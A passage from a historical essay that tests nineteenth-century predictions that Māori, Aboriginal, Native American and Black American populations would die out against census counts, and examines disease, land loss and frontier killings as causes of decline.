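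The hospital returns were no better. Nightingale had to estimate admissions by adding the deaths to the recoveries. Cape Coast, in West Africa, reported no deaths from fevers or chest complaints, which she took as proof of bad record-keeping. The surgeon at Port Louis in Mauritius explained that people avoided the hospital until they were past saving, so 108 of its 696 deaths in 1860 came within a day of admission. We can learn little from such a hospital about how often people died outside it. The returns did show that causes of death varied by place. In the tropics, patients died mostly of dysentery, fevers and smallpox. Tuberculosis and related diseases accounted for 70.6 per cent of hospital deaths at King William's Town, on the eastern Cape frontier, and more than 40 per cent in the Canadian hospitals.

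Nightingale knew all this, and said she had published the paper because there was nothing in it, "in order that something might come out of nothing". Her firmest conclusion was that most of the deaths came from "mitigable or preventible" diseases, and that the colonial authorities were responsible for preventing them. She recommended better-ventilated schools with outdoor work, land for the tribes' exclusive use, and a ban, by force if necessary, on selling them liquor. She blamed foul air for tuberculosis, nineteen years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes it, but better ventilation does reduce its spread in crowded rooms.

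She had asked, "Can we civilize these people without killing them?" Some of her correspondents denied that there was any decline. Officials in Ceylon replied that the population was growing near the large towns and shrinking only in remote districts without schools, the reverse of what the dying-race claim implied. A doctor in Canada West, now southern Ontario, reported that the tribe he attended grew every year. John Ferguson, the colonial surgeon of Western Australia, accepted that Aboriginal people were dying but blamed the "vices and diseases" of "unprincipled Europeans" rather than civilisation.

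Richard MacDonnell, governor of South Australia, sent a very different answer. He wrote that no people had ever struck him so strongly as "a perishable and doomed race". He cited as evidence that he nearly always had to release Aboriginal prisoners early because long confinement tended to kill them. He inferred that they were close to the lower animals, when the obvious inference was that his prisons were deadly. Darwin later passed over a similar point about the exiled Tasmanians.

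The most worrying figures came from William Thomas, a former assistant protector who had worked with the tribes around Melbourne for twenty years. Between April 1839 and the end of 1859 he recorded 210 deaths and 28 births, and most of the babies died within a month. Only 35 people were left. His notes on the dead repeatedly list drink and murder, and record that the authorities executed five people and shot two. The decline in that district was undeniable, but Thomas's record cannot show that it would have happened whatever the colonists did.

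### Māori doctors and the prediction

In New Zealand, two Māori physicians were able to treat the people whom others mourned as a dying race. Māui Pōmare, who had trained in the United States, became the government's health officer for Māori in 1901, and Te Rangi Hiroa (Peter Buck) joined him a few years later. Pōmare travelled between villages, urging people to replace damp houses, dig latrines and protect their water. He worked through Māori councils, which had legal powers to make sanitary rules.

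In 1907 Archdeacon Walsh told the Auckland Institute that the Māori race was "sick unto death" and "already potentially dead". *The Passing of the Maori*, a newspaper report on Papers Past, records Pōmare's reply in the discussion that the Māori was doomed "not to extinction but to absorption". He said that nearly 80 per cent of South Island Māori already had some European ancestry. That July, the Manawatu Times' *The Passing of the Maori* (1907) printed another answer, from a speaker who counted himself among the Māori. He said the British had taken hundreds or thousands of years to reach their present state, whereas "we have been brought into the fierce light of civilisation almost at a flash". In asking for time, he assumed that a people can adapt.

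Te Rangi Hiroa gave the fullest answer in *The Passing of the Maori* (1924), a paper he had read to the same institute in 1922. He went through the old predictions and checked whether they had come true, remarking drily that Māori had not availed themselves of the quick and easy death that Dr Newman had prescribed. Walter Buller had said in 1884 that only a remnant would survive in twenty-five years, that is, by 1909. Walsh had called the 1906 census the first reliable one and said that the next would show a fall, but it showed a rise.

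Newman had argued in the 1880s that Māori must disappear because they had too few women. Te Rangi Hiroa found that there were 890 women for every 1,000 men in 1921, up from 766 in 1859. The share of the Māori population under fifteen had also risen, from 34.1 per cent in 1891 to 40 per cent in 1921. He agreed that the population had earlier fallen terribly, and blamed imported guns, diseases and alcohol and the "unnecessary European wars" of the 1840s and 1860s. He attributed the recovery to the removal of these causes. Christianity had helped to end the fighting between tribes, and Māori now had health councils, nurses and sanitary inspectors. Health workers had given more than 2,000 typhoid inoculations in the previous year or so. He said that earlier writers had relied on "an implied law that all dark-skinned races die out" after contact with civilisation.

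This is a strong refutation of the forecast but a weaker explanation of the recovery, because Te Rangi Hiroa did not measure how many deaths the health work had prevented, and the census count had begun to rise before Pōmare took up his post. He also did not rule out the supposed law for other peoples. He thought that five centuries in a cool climate had made Māori hardier than other Polynesians, whom he described as easy-going, and he accepted that some Pacific peoples might be close to extinction.

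Like Pōmare, Te Rangi Hiroa expected absorption. Of 4,039 pupils in 94 Native schools, 50.1 per cent had some European ancestry, and he thought that Māori and Europeans would eventually merge into "a future type of New-Zealander". White New Zealanders adopted a similar prediction when their earlier one, that Māori would die out, failed. But Te Rangi Hiroa applied it to both peoples. He reminded his audience that white New Zealanders were themselves a mixture of the peoples who had invaded Britain, and that neither they nor Māori could claim racial purity.

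### Reformers who accepted the prediction

Many white sympathisers never questioned the forecast. Captain Collinson, an army engineer in Auckland in the mid-nineteenth century, expected that scarcely one Māori would be alive in fifty years and wanted to "let them die out as quietly as possible". NZETC's *The Maori*, an online edition of a later history, counts the poet and statesman Alfred Domett among the friendly colonists who thought the same. In South Australia, Matthew Moorhouse, whose job had been to protect Aboriginal people, wrote to Nightingale that they "must eventually disappear altogether". Nightingale told her readers to feel "no surprise at the gradual extinction of these unhappy races", although the same paper attributes most of the deaths to preventable causes.

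That concession weakened the reformers' case. Those who sought only food and protection for a people's last years had no reason to ask for seats in parliament or enough land to support later generations. Their opponents could agree with them about the cruelty and still spend very little, since the need was expected to pass soon.

In 1858, a committee of Victoria's Legislative Council heard William Hull's view that Providence required Aboriginal people to give way. The members did not accept it. In their report, which Nightingale quotes at length, they named the white occupation of the country, hunger and ill-treatment as causes of the decline, and said that the government should have provided for people when it took their hunting grounds. But they decided that the "great cause" was a craving for spirits that it "seems utterly impossible to eradicate", which put much of the blame back on the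 victims. *A doomed race?* connects the humanitarians' shrinking idea of justice with Australian governments' next step, "tidying up" by pushing people of mixed descent away from Aboriginal communities.

I don't think these reformers were dishonest. Anyone who read Thomas's figures in 1860 had good reason to fear that the Aboriginal people around Melbourne would soon be gone. But the reformers were wrong to treat that fear as settled knowledge about every Aboriginal community in Australia, and about what governments could do.

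### Cooper's petition

William Cooper, a Yorta Yorta man from the Murray River, shared the same fear but drew the opposite conclusion. He had worked as a shearer and drover and belonged to two trade unions. In his seventies he moved to Melbourne, where he could claim an old-age pension, and in August 1933 he began collecting signatures for a petition to King George V.

The petition asked the King to "prevent the extinction of the Aboriginal race", secure better conditions, and grant Aboriginal people the power to propose a member of the federal parliament. The Conversation's *90 years ago Yorta Yorta leader William Cooper petitioned the king* identifies the seat in parliament as the key demand. According to a press report reproduced by Monash University (2022), the petition argued that the Crown's commission to the first colonists had required them to care for the original inhabitants and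 their heirs, and that the King's governments had broken it by expropriating Aboriginal land and denying its owners legal status.

McGregor observes that white Australians had long regarded extinction as destiny rather than as "contingent upon certain courses of action". Cooper treated it as something the King could prevent, which meant that ministers who let it happen were to blame. He used the prospect of extinction, which had served as a reason to expect nothing from governments, to demand land, law and a voice. Cooper (1933), in *William Cooper to the Prime Minister, Joseph Lyons, 23 October 1933*, supported his case by praising another part of the Empire for finding "ways and means to preserve the Eskimo Race".

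Cooper needed permission to circulate his petition among most of the people he wanted to reach, because they lived under state protection boards that controlled access to them. In *William Cooper to the Board for the Protection of the Aborigines* (1933), he "most humbly" asked Western Australia's officials to let the people in their charge sign. South Australia agreed to a similar request, Sydney passed it on to the federal government, and Queensland refused. The Select Committee of 1837 had wanted the executive to protect Aboriginal people from settlers, but a century later executive officials were deciding whether Aboriginal people could petition the King.

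Cooper still gathered more than 1,800 signatures, according to History Guild's *William Cooper*, and the federal government received the petition in August 1937. By February 1938 the Cabinet had decided not to send it to the King, by then George VI. Cooper's grandson, Boydie Turner, kept up the campaign, and Deadly Story's *Uncle William Cooper petitions the King of England for Aboriginal rights* reports that a replica reached George V's granddaughter, Queen Elizabeth II, in 2014.

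## Population counts and the predictions they refuted

When William Cooper asked the King in 1933 to prevent the extinction of Aboriginal people, nobody had a reliable count of them. Queensland's official estimates had dropped from 70,000 in 1881 to 20,000 in 1886. Anyone who expected the same percentage decline every five years would have predicted fewer than 500 Aboriginal people in Queensland by 1901, but the estimate for that year was 26,670.

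Settlers and police killed many people in Queensland in these years, and the population may well have been falling throughout, but the difference between two guesses cannot show how fast. From Federation in 1901, the Australian constitution required officials to leave "aboriginal natives" out of population counts, and voters did not remove that clause until 1967.

New Zealand had better figures. They were good enough for people to make numerical forecasts from them, which we can now check.

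### Fenton's method

The method came from *Observations on the State of the Aboriginal Inhabitants of New Zealand*, a report by the magistrate Francis Dart Fenton that New Zealand's government published in 1859 to invite suggestions for a remedy. Fenton gave the Māori population in 1858 as 56,049, the first official total, which he had compiled from returns by local missionaries, officials and settlers.

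The returns varied in quality. In Canterbury the collector worked from a list that named every Māori in the province. For Rotorua, Taupō and much of the east coast, collectors sent in estimates, such as 6,800 for one district and 2,000 for another. These estimates make up more than a quarter of the national total. Several collectors said Māori disliked being counted, and Fenton noted that Māori were especially suspicious of any inquiry connected with land.

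There was no earlier count from which to measure a trend, but three missionaries in the Waikato district had listed the people there by name in 1844. Fenton chose several tribes from their list, 1,699 people in all, and found out who had since died or left and who had been born or moved in. By 1858 the same tribes had 1,369 members, a fall of 19.42 per cent.

Fenton then assumed that the whole Māori population would keep shrinking at this rate. Every fourteen years, he multiplied the total by 0.8058:

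- 1858: 56,049
- 1872: 45,164
- 1886: 36,393
- 1900: 29,326

He continued the series to 1956, when he expected 12,564.

The sample was small and came from one district. Fenton defended it by pointing out that some of the tribes lived a hundred miles apart and ate different food, yet all had declined, though not equally. Rangiaohia, a wheat-growing settlement, lost only 13.10 per cent of its people, even though for years more Europeans had lived there than in the rest of Waikato combined. If contact with Europeans were fatal in itself, Rangiaohia should have done worst. Fenton drew this conclusion himself, writing that the theory of coloured races fading before white ones had "never been satisfactorily established as a law of nature". Nine pages later, however, he allowed that some "mysterious and inscrutable" law might prevent any species from lasting beyond a certain period.

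He also had evidence that the rate could change. Of the 475 children on the 1844 list, 192 had died by 1858. At a mission school in the same district, where the children had milk, wheat and decent lodging, the yearly death rate was less than half as high. Fenton calculated that at the school's rate only 82 of the 475 would have died. On his numbers, the sample would then have shrunk by about 13 per cent instead of 19. The comparison is shaky, because the school had only about 54 pupils at a time and six deaths in all, but it suggested that the government could start with food and lodging. Fenton's table shows what would happen if the causes of the decline remained, and he wrote that Māori numbers must go on falling until somebody discovered and removed those causes.

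Fenton made similar forecasts for white settlers. He assumed a steady rate of natural increase plus a fixed allowance for immigration, and expected the province of Auckland to have about 390,000 white inhabitants by 1900. The 1901 census counted about 176,000. His projections were too low for Māori and much too high for Auckland's settlers, in both cases because he had extended a short run of figures over forty years.

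### Darwin's figures carried forward

Darwin thought Fenton's report "admirable" and headed his notes on it "All Used". He discussed it in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (the relevant chapter is on the website Classics in the History of Psychology), but he left out the mission school and Fenton's doubts about a law of nature. He also described the fall of 19.42 per cent as though it came from estimates "in many districts", when it came from the Waikato sample.

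Darwin then added two newer figures from Alexander Kennedy's book *New Zealand* (1873). He wrote that there had been 53,700 Māori in 1858 and only 36,359 in 1872, and put an exclamation mark after the result, a fall of 32.29 per cent. He did not project this rate into the future himself, but we can do so by Fenton's method. If 32.29 per cent of a population is lost in fourteen years, 67.71 per cent remains:

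- 1886: 36,359 × 0.6771 = about 24,600
- 1900: 24,600 × 0.6771 = about 16,700

By 2023, at the same rate, there would have been about 540 Māori in the world.

Te Rangi Hiroa collected the official counts in his 1910 medical thesis, *Medicine Amongst the Maoris, in Ancient and Modern Times*, and later checked the old predictions against the census. The table sets these counts beside the two projections. The last row adds the census count for 1956, the final year in Fenton's table.

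| Year | Fenton's projection | Darwin's figures carried forward | Nearest official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | 56,049 | 53,700 | 56,049 |
| 1872 | 45,164 | 36,359 | 37,502 (1871) and 45,470 (1874) |
| 1886 | 36,393 | 24,600 | 41,969 |
| 1900 | 29,326 | 16,700 | 43,143 (1901) |
| 1956 | 12,564 | 3,500 | about 137,000 |

In 1901 there were more than two and a half times as many Māori as Darwin's figures implied, and nearly 50% more than Fenton had projected. In 2023, 887,493 people identified as Māori, according to Stats NZ's *2023 Census national data*.

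Darwin also seems to have copied a date wrongly. In *Abstract of Kennedy, New Zealand*, he dated the figure of 53,700 to 1856 instead of 1858, although he had just been reading Fenton's report, which gave the official total for 1858. With the later date, the fall would have taken sixteen years instead of fourteen, and the projection for 1900 would rise to about 18,400. The forecast would still be wrong, but the error shows how casually Darwin handled a number he had marked with an exclamation mark.

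### Why the projection failed

The count at the end of Darwin's period was much too low. Between 1871 and 1874 the official Māori population rose by 21 per cent, from 37,502 to 45,470, which is faster than births alone could explain. Officials supposed that they had found people whom the earlier counts had missed.

The missing people greatly affect the result. If we keep the 1858 total of 56,049 but use the 1874 count for the end of the period instead of Kennedy's figure for 1872, the projection for 1900 nearly doubles, from 16,700 to about 32,400. A single bad count largely explains why the population seemed about to vanish rather than merely to be shrinking.

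Official estimates of the Māori population fell by nearly 17,000, from 55,336 in 1861 to 38,540 in 1867, but war made the later figure unreliable. Fighting broke out in Taranaki in 1860, and British and colonial troops invaded Waikato in 1863. Historians usually put the number of Māori killed in the fighting at about 2,000. Others died of hunger and illness, but many survivors had moved into country that the government did not control, where officials could not count them. Observers who took the 1860s as typical were assuming that wartime conditions would be permanent.

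The forecast would have failed even with an accurate count, because the rate of change varied. From 1874 to 1896 the official figures fell by about 1 per cent a year in some periods and held steady or rose slightly in others. They then rose by 1.6 per cent a year until 1901 and by 2 per cent a year over the next five years. Te Rangi Hiroa warned in his thesis that the early counts were only approximate, and said that many people at the time doubted the full size of the later increase. He claimed only that the rapid decline had stopped.

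A steady percentage fall also never reaches zero, and Fenton's table ends with 12,564 people still alive. To predict extinction from such a decline, a forecaster has to assume that it will speed up. Nothing in Fenton's figures supported that assumption, but he feared that so weakened a population would go to "its final catastrophe at a greatly accelerated pace".

Fenton was still right that the Māori population was declining. Kennedy put it at 80,000 or 100,000 in 1840, and by the 1890s it had fallen to about half of that or less. Fenton also had a better reason than most to expect the fall to continue. His sample had one child for every 2.57 adults in 1844, but only one for every 3.27 in 1858. A population with so few children normally shrinks for at least another generation, and Māori numbers kept falling for nearly forty more years.

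### Hoffman's forecast for Black Americans

Fenton had pointed to the slave states of the American South to show that a people could multiply in misery. The Black population of Georgia, for example, rose from 149,656 in 1820 to 280,944 in 1840. By the 1890s some white American writers were arguing that freedom would cause the Black population to decline. The best known was Frederick Hoffman, a German-born statistician at the Prudential, a large life insurance company. In *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896) he compiled several hundred pages of figures on death, disease and crime. He concluded that Black Americans had lost the virtues that slavery had taught them and that "gradual extinction" was "only a matter of time". Aragon (2024) quotes the passage in *Constructions of racial savagery in early twentieth-century U.S. narratives of white civilization*.

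Unlike the Māori of Fenton's day, the people Hoffman described were increasing. The census recorded about 6.6 million Black Americans in 1880 and 7.5 million in 1890. But the 1870 census had missed roughly half a million Black southerners in the disorder after the Civil War. Because the 1880 census included them, the population appeared to have grown by 35 per cent in the 1870s, while the corrected 1870 count gives about 22 per cent. This made the fall to 14 per cent in the 1880s look much more alarming. The undercounts in New Zealand and the American South both made a population's prospects look worse than they were.

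Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, replied to Hoffman in 1897 in the first paper published by the American Negro Academy, a society of Black scholars. He challenged the census figures Hoffman relied on, especially those of 1890. He accepted that Black Americans died at higher rates than white Americans but attributed this to how and where they had to live. Hoffman had assumed that any difference left after a rough comparison of the two races must be due to race. Miller objected that Hoffman had never compared Black and white people who lived in the same conditions.

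W. E. B. Du Bois, then a young sociologist, reviewed the book in the same year and added a comparison that Hoffman had left out. Death rates in several cities with white populations, including Montreal, Naples, Belfast and Budapest, had recently matched or exceeded those of Black residents of American cities, yet nobody concluded that the Irish or the Hungarians were dying out. Du Bois also objected to treating Black Americans as one group with one tendency. Since emancipation some had prospered and others had fallen into poverty, so an average for the whole race could not reveal a racial trait.

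These replies were strong even without later data, which also supported them. Black Americans numbered 8.8 million in 1900, up 18 per cent in ten years, and about 41 million in 2020, or 47 million including people who also reported another race. The forecast still harmed Black families, who lost protection when insurers cited Hoffman's work and turned them away.

Aragon shows that, unlike Hoffman, most white writers on the "Negro problem" complained that Black Americans were there to stay. In 1889 Theodore Roosevelt, the future president, worried about white settlers in South Africa because the native population "neither dies out nor recedes before their advance". The popular race theorist Lothrop Stoddard wrote in 1920 that Africans had a "superabundant animal vitality". Within about thirty years, race theorists used the same supposed inferiority to explain both why Black people would die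 out and why they would not, so their explanation could not predict either outcome.

### Low points and recoveries

Māori, Aboriginal and Native American populations reached their lowest recorded levels between the 1890s and the 1930s, when the dying-race claim had the most scientific support.

| Population | Low point | Recent official total |
|---|---|---|
| Māori | just under 40,000 (1896) | 887,493 (2023 census) |
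| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | about 74,000 (1933) | about 984,000 (2021 estimate) |
| American Indians and Alaska Natives | about 237,000, without Alaska (1900) | 3.7 million, or 9.7 million including people who also reported another race (2020 census) |

The early figures are uncertain. The official Māori count was lower in 1871 than in 1896, but the 1871 count missed so many people that the true low more likely came in 1896. Later official tables raise the 1896 figure to about 42,000 by adding people of mixed ancestry who were living among Europeans. The Australian figure is an estimate that the demographer L. R. Smith reconstructed in 1980 from incomplete records.

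The recent figures also have problems. The Australian Bureau of Statistics counted 812,728 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in its 2021 census, then raised the total to allow for people it had missed. Waatea News' *Māori Population Nears One Million Mark* (2026) reported an estimate of 932,300 Māori in New Zealand in June 2025, or 17.5 per cent of the population.

### Who counts as Indigenous

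Part of the growth comes from changes in who is counted as Māori. For most of the twentieth century, New Zealand's census generally classed people as Māori only if at least half their ancestry was Māori. People now choose their own ethnicity and may name more than one. Stats NZ's *People of Māori descent living in Aotearoa New Zealand* distinguishes ethnicity, a cultural affiliation, from descent, which depends on genealogy. In 2023 the census recorded 978,246 people of Māori descent, about 91,000 more than identified as Māori by ethnicity.

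New Zealand's statisticians separate some of these effects. The Māori population grew by 20,900 in the year to June 2021. Births minus deaths accounted for 13,150 of this, according to Scoop's *Māori Population Estimates*, and the rest came from migration and from people who changed the ethnicity they reported. In 2023, by contrast, births minus deaths accounted for all but 300 of the 12,900 increase, according to RNZ's *Māori population grows to 904,100*. A Stats NZ spokesman quoted in 1News' *Māori ethnic population nears million* (2025) attributed the population's faster growth mainly to high birth rates and a young population.

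In Australia, more of the increase comes from people changing how they identify. The census count of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people rose by 25 per cent between 2016 and 2021, and the Bureau of Statistics found that births, deaths and migration explained less than half of the rise. Much of the rest came from people who had not reported being Indigenous in 2016 but did in 2021. Some had been afraid to say so, or had only recently learned of their Indigenous ancestry.

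The effect is largest in the United States. Until 1960 census-takers usually decided a person's race by looking or by asking neighbours. Since then people have increasingly answered for themselves, and since 2000 they have been able to choose several races. The number reporting that they were American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race, rose from 5.2 million in 2010 to 9.7 million in 2020. Births cannot produce an increase of nearly 90 per cent in ten years. The Census Bureau had changed the form to invite more detailed answers and changed how it coded them. Many of the additional people may have no tie to any tribe.

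To measure the real recovery, we can use counts from before the rules changed. In 1956, when New Zealand still used the half-ancestry rule, there were about 137,000 Māori, more than three times as many as in 1901. In 1950, before Americans could choose their own race, the census recorded about 343,000 Indians, up from 237,000 in 1900. This growth is much smaller than the modern totals suggest, especially in the United States, but it is enough to refute a prediction of extinction.

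A census that leaves out the children of mixed marriages records a people as shrinking even while its families grow, so the older, narrower definition is no more accurate than the broader one. Barnard, for example, left out Fanny Cochrane Smith's eleven children. McGregor notes that writers who cited Tasmania as a proven extinction knew that people of Tasmanian descent were living on the islands of Bass Strait. In 2021, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Tasmanians still argue over some of those claims, but nobody disputes that the families from the islands survived.

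### Losses hidden in the totals

A national total can rise while particular peoples within it disappear. Shanawdithit, the last person known to have lived as a Beothuk, died in Newfoundland in 1829. Some Mi'kmaq families say they have Beothuk ancestors, but no Beothuk community outlived her. In California, settlers had all but destroyed the Yahi by the 1870s. The last known member, a man anthropologists called Ishi, died in San Francisco in 1916, although the Native American population as a whole has grown since then.

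Fenton's total for 1858 included 510 people on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. He did not separate them by origin, but some were Moriori, the islands' first inhabitants. Māori from Taranaki had invaded on a European ship in 1835 and killed or enslaved the Moriori. Of about 1,700 Moriori, 101 were left by 1862. Their descendants are a recognised people today, but the last fluent speakers of their language died around 1900.

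Languages have fared worse than populations almost everywhere. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people spoke more than 250 languages when the British arrived. A 2020 national report found that only twelve were still relatively strong, with children learning them at home. None of Tasmania's original languages survived as a spoken language. Aboriginal Tasmanians now teach their children palawa kani, a language they have put together since the 1990s from colonists' word lists and the few words and songs their families remembered.

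## Medical, archaeological and conflict records on why populations fell

Rising census totals do not settle whether the decline was necessary, because a population can recover even from losses that nobody could have prevented. The answer depends on why people died. If most died of diseases that no government of the time could have stopped, believers in a natural law were partly right about the decline, though wrong that it would end in extinction. If people died because colonists had starved, exiled or shot them, the believers were wrong about both. These causes are hard to separate, because a family driven off its fishing grounds eats less, and a hungry child is more likely to die of measles.

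### The virgin-soil thesis

The historian Alfred Crosby gave the medical explanation its modern form in 1976. He defined virgin-soil epidemics as epidemics among people who have had "no previous contact" with a disease and are therefore "immunologically almost defenseless". Smallpox and measles circulated constantly in Europe, so most people caught them as children, when many viral infections are milder. The survivors' antibodies protected them against a second attack. When a ship carried one of these viruses to a place that had never had it, nobody had antibodies, and parents fell ill in the same weeks as their children. There might be no one well enough to fetch water, nurse the sick or plant the next crop. People who could have survived the infection died of thirst or hunger, and a second new disease might arrive before the survivors had recovered.

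This sequence does not depend on race. Smallpox returned to Iceland in 1707 after a long absence and killed about 18,000 of the island's roughly 50,000 people in one year.

The best-known Australian case is the smallpox that Tench and Collins saw around Port Jackson in 1789. In 2026 a team led by Cody Nitschke modelled its spread. Flinders University's *Modelling reveals Sydney's 1789 smallpox outbreak killed up to 220,000 Indigenous Australians* puts the likely death toll between 40,000 and 220,000, an estimate that depends partly on the team's assumed death rate of 60 per cent. Some historians had thought that fishermen from Makassar, in what is now Indonesia, brought the disease to the north coast. According to Live Science's *British vial of smallpox scabs triggered the devastating 1789 outbreak*, the model showed that it could not have spread from there to the south-east, whereas an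 outbreak starting near Port Jackson fitted. The British surgeons had brought smallpox matter in bottles, but nobody knows how it might have got out.

Other researchers think the disease was chickenpox, which would mean far fewer deaths. La Croix and Maxwell-Stewart (2024), in *Indigenous populations of the Pacific and American West*, point out that which disease it was greatly affects any model, because the two spread and kill at different rates. Historians have similarly disagreed about Mexico. Francis Brooks called the smallpox of 1520 a mild attack of the kind Europeans were used to. In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, Robert McCaa compared the Spanish accounts with those in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and concluded that the epidemic was a catastrophe.

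### Hunger, displacement and overwork

Later writers often reduced Crosby's argument to the claim that American Indians had "no immunity". David S. Jones, a historian with medical training, challenged that claim in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003). He accepted that Indians had died in enormous numbers, that epidemics were the main cause, and that several of the diseases were new to them, but he disputed that the newness of the diseases explains how many people died.

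"No immunity" can mean that a people lacks inherited resistance, or that its members have not yet acquired antibodies. The evidence for an inherited difference is weak. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, and Jones doubts that natural selection had time to make Europeans much more resistant by 1500. The immunologist Francis Black found that isolated peoples of the Amazon responded normally to measles and to several vaccines. Some studies do suggest an inherited weakness against tuberculosis, although heavy parasite loads could cause the same weakness.

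Colonised populations did lack antibodies, but this mattered only for certain diseases. Pneumonia and diarrhoea may have killed more people than smallpox, and having had them before gives little protection to anyone.

Jones argues that the death toll depended heavily on how people were living when a disease arrived. In 1837 smallpox reached the Mandans of the upper Missouri after a winter of famine, while cold rain kept them crowded in their lodges. Europeans in bad conditions also died in large numbers. Measles killed more than 20 per cent of infected soldiers in the American Civil War, and 40 per cent during the Prussian siege of Paris.

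Losses also varied widely between neighbouring regions. After the conquest, the population fell by 98 per cent on the coast of Peru (a ratio of 58 to one) and by about 71 per cent in the highlands (3.4 to one). Jones thinks that social conditions explain most of these differences, but altitude must explain some of them, because malaria and many parasites thrive in warm lowlands. Jones concedes that either a shared biological weakness or a shared experience of hunger and upheaval could explain why losses were high everywhere.

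Disease explains less well why so many populations kept shrinking. La Croix and Maxwell-Stewart report an argument, consistent with Malthus, that if disease had been the only cause, Indigenous populations would have recovered within a few generations, especially from infections that left survivors immune. Jones notes that a population can shrink by about 90 per cent in a century if deaths exceed births by only 2 or 3 per cent of the population a year. Hunger, overwork and the loss of land could keep deaths that far above births without any great epidemic.

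Jones also compares the modern phrase "no immunity" with the Puritans' belief that God had sent plagues to clear New England for them. Both explanations place the cause of death in the victims and make the outcome look unavoidable. He quotes recent historians who wrote that Indians were "doomed to die". Most of these historians condemned colonialism, but they still described the deaths in immunological terms that made them seem natural.

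### A comparison of Pacific islands

If land made the difference, peoples who met the same diseases but kept their land should have fared better. In *Disease and social diversity* (1994), the medical sociologist Stephen Kunitz looked for such cases by comparing similar peoples, so that he could see the effect of their few differences. Hawaiians and Samoans, for example, were both Polynesian peoples who farmed and fished on tropical islands and met many of the same imported infections. But foreigners acquired most of the private land in Hawai'i, while Samoans kept most of theirs. Kunitz concluded that the Hawaiians suffered more because of how colonists had taken the land.

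More recent figures for Hawai'i and two other Polynesian peoples allow a rough check. La Croix and Maxwell-Stewart give the range for Hawai'i. Te Ara estimates that by the 1890s the Māori population had fallen to about 40 per cent of its level before contact. For Tonga, the archaeologists Phillip Parton and Geoffrey Clark scanned the main island, Tongatapu, with airborne lasers and estimated its former population from the remains of house sites.

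| Islands | Land by about 1900 | Change in population |
|---|---|---|
| Hawai'i | Foreigners held most private land | Down 82 to 93 per cent, 1778 to 1853 |
| New Zealand | Māori had lost more than four-fifths | Down about 60 per cent by the 1890s |
| Tongatapu | The law barred sales to foreigners | Down 70 to 86 per cent in about fifty years |
| Samoa | Samoans kept most of it | Unknown before 1853, then up about a tenth by 1900 |

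Tongatapu is a serious difficulty for Kunitz's explanation because its population fell even though Tongans did not lose their land. Archaeology (2022) reports a fall from between 50,000 and 60,000 people to 10,000, and Australian National University's *New data reveals impact of contact with Pacific nations* (2022) attributes the losses to introduced disease. Tongans also fought a long series of civil wars in those years.

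In Hawai'i, most of the population decline came before most of the land loss. Recent estimates put the Hawaiian population at between 400,000 and one million in 1778, though the higher estimates are controversial. Bushnell, in *"The Horror" Reconsidered*, challenged the historian David Stannard's figure of 800,000. By 1853 there were only about 71,000 Hawaiians. The kingdom began to divide the land into private property in 1848, and foreigners bought most of their share after that.

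Kunitz's comparison fits the second half of the century better. Between 1853 and 1885 the number of Hawaiians fell again, by more than two-fifths, to about 40,000, while the number of Samoans rose from about 34,000 in 1853 to about 38,000 in 1900. Losing land seems to have had less effect on the first collapse than on whether a people then recovered. Jones's argument is also strongest on recovery.

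Even this comparison is far from a controlled experiment. Hundreds of whaling ships a year called at Hawaiian ports in the 1840s, while Samoans had fewer visitors to infect them. Only a handful of island groups can be compared, and they differed in government, trade and geography as well as in land. The demographer Ian Pool argues in *Māori Health, Colonization and Post-Colonization* that colonisation damages the health of Indigenous peoples whether or not settlers come to outnumber them.

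### Counting the killings

Australian and American historians have tried to count the people whom colonists killed outright. The University of Newcastle's *Colonial Frontier Massacres in Australia, 1788-1930* (2025) describes a map that a team led by the historian Lyndall Ryan built. The team defined a massacre as the deliberate killing of six or more relatively undefended people in one operation. They chose six because Aboriginal hunting groups often had about twenty members, and a group that lost six could struggle to feed itself or resist the next attack.

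The researchers used newspapers, police reports, settlers' diaries and Aboriginal accounts, and rated the strength of the evidence for each site from one to three stars. Where a source said six to ten people died, they recorded six. Killers usually kept quiet and often burned the bodies, so some of the best evidence comes from people who talked decades later, when they no longer feared arrest.

The final version, from 2024, lists 438 sites and at least 10,657 deaths. The death count fell from 11,257 in the 2022 version, which listed 421 sites, after the team lowered several very high tolls that rested only on late and poorly supported accounts. In thirteen of the massacres, Aboriginal people killed colonists or other outsiders. Soldiers, police or other government agents took part in about half of all the massacres. Only one massacre, at Myall Creek in 1838, led to any attackers being convicted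 and hanged. The last massacres took place in 1928.

The total leaves out every killing of fewer than six people and every massacre that left too little evidence. Raymond Evans and Robert Ørsted-Jensen estimated that 66,680 people, including settlers, were killed on the Queensland frontier alone. They projected from a sample of documented clashes to the many they believed had gone unrecorded. Mark Finnane and Jonathan Richards, whose criticism La Croix and Maxwell-Stewart summarise, object that nobody knows whether the documented clashes were typical, so the surviving records cannot support so exact a number. They do not doubt that the Native Police, a government force, killed on a momentous scale.

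In *An American Genocide* (2016), Benjamin Madley searched for every reported killing of Indians by outsiders in California between 1846 and 1873, and listed each with its date, place and source. He counted between 9,492 and 16,094 deaths in battles, massacres and individual killings. He estimates that the state's Indian population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1870, so the killings he documents would account for between 8 and 13 per cent of the fall. The historian Gary Clayton Anderson thinks the true number was much lower, perhaps 2,000, and calls what happened ethnic cleansing rather than genocide.

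Even on Madley's figures, most of the people California lost did not die by violence, but the war Governor Burnett called inevitable was still a significant cause because it also deprived people of food. People who fled an attack left their winter food behind and could not safely return to fish or gather acorns. The economic historian Noel Butlin, who modelled the Aboriginal population of Australia, thought that killing people and taking their resources were often so closely connected that nobody could separate the effects.

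### Tasmania

Believers in the dying-race claim saw Tasmania as their proof. Its Aboriginal people, the palawa, had lived there for at least 40,000 years, and the British removed almost all of them from the main island in about thirty years. Yet nobody has found evidence that smallpox or chickenpox, the usual medical explanation for a sudden collapse, reached Tasmania.

#### How many people there were

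Colonists writing between 1815 and 1820 thought there had been 7,000 to 10,000 palawa. After the government removed the survivors, most writers gave lower estimates, and in 1843 the Quaker traveller James Backhouse said there had never been more than 1,000. These lower estimates made the colonists' responsibility look smaller.

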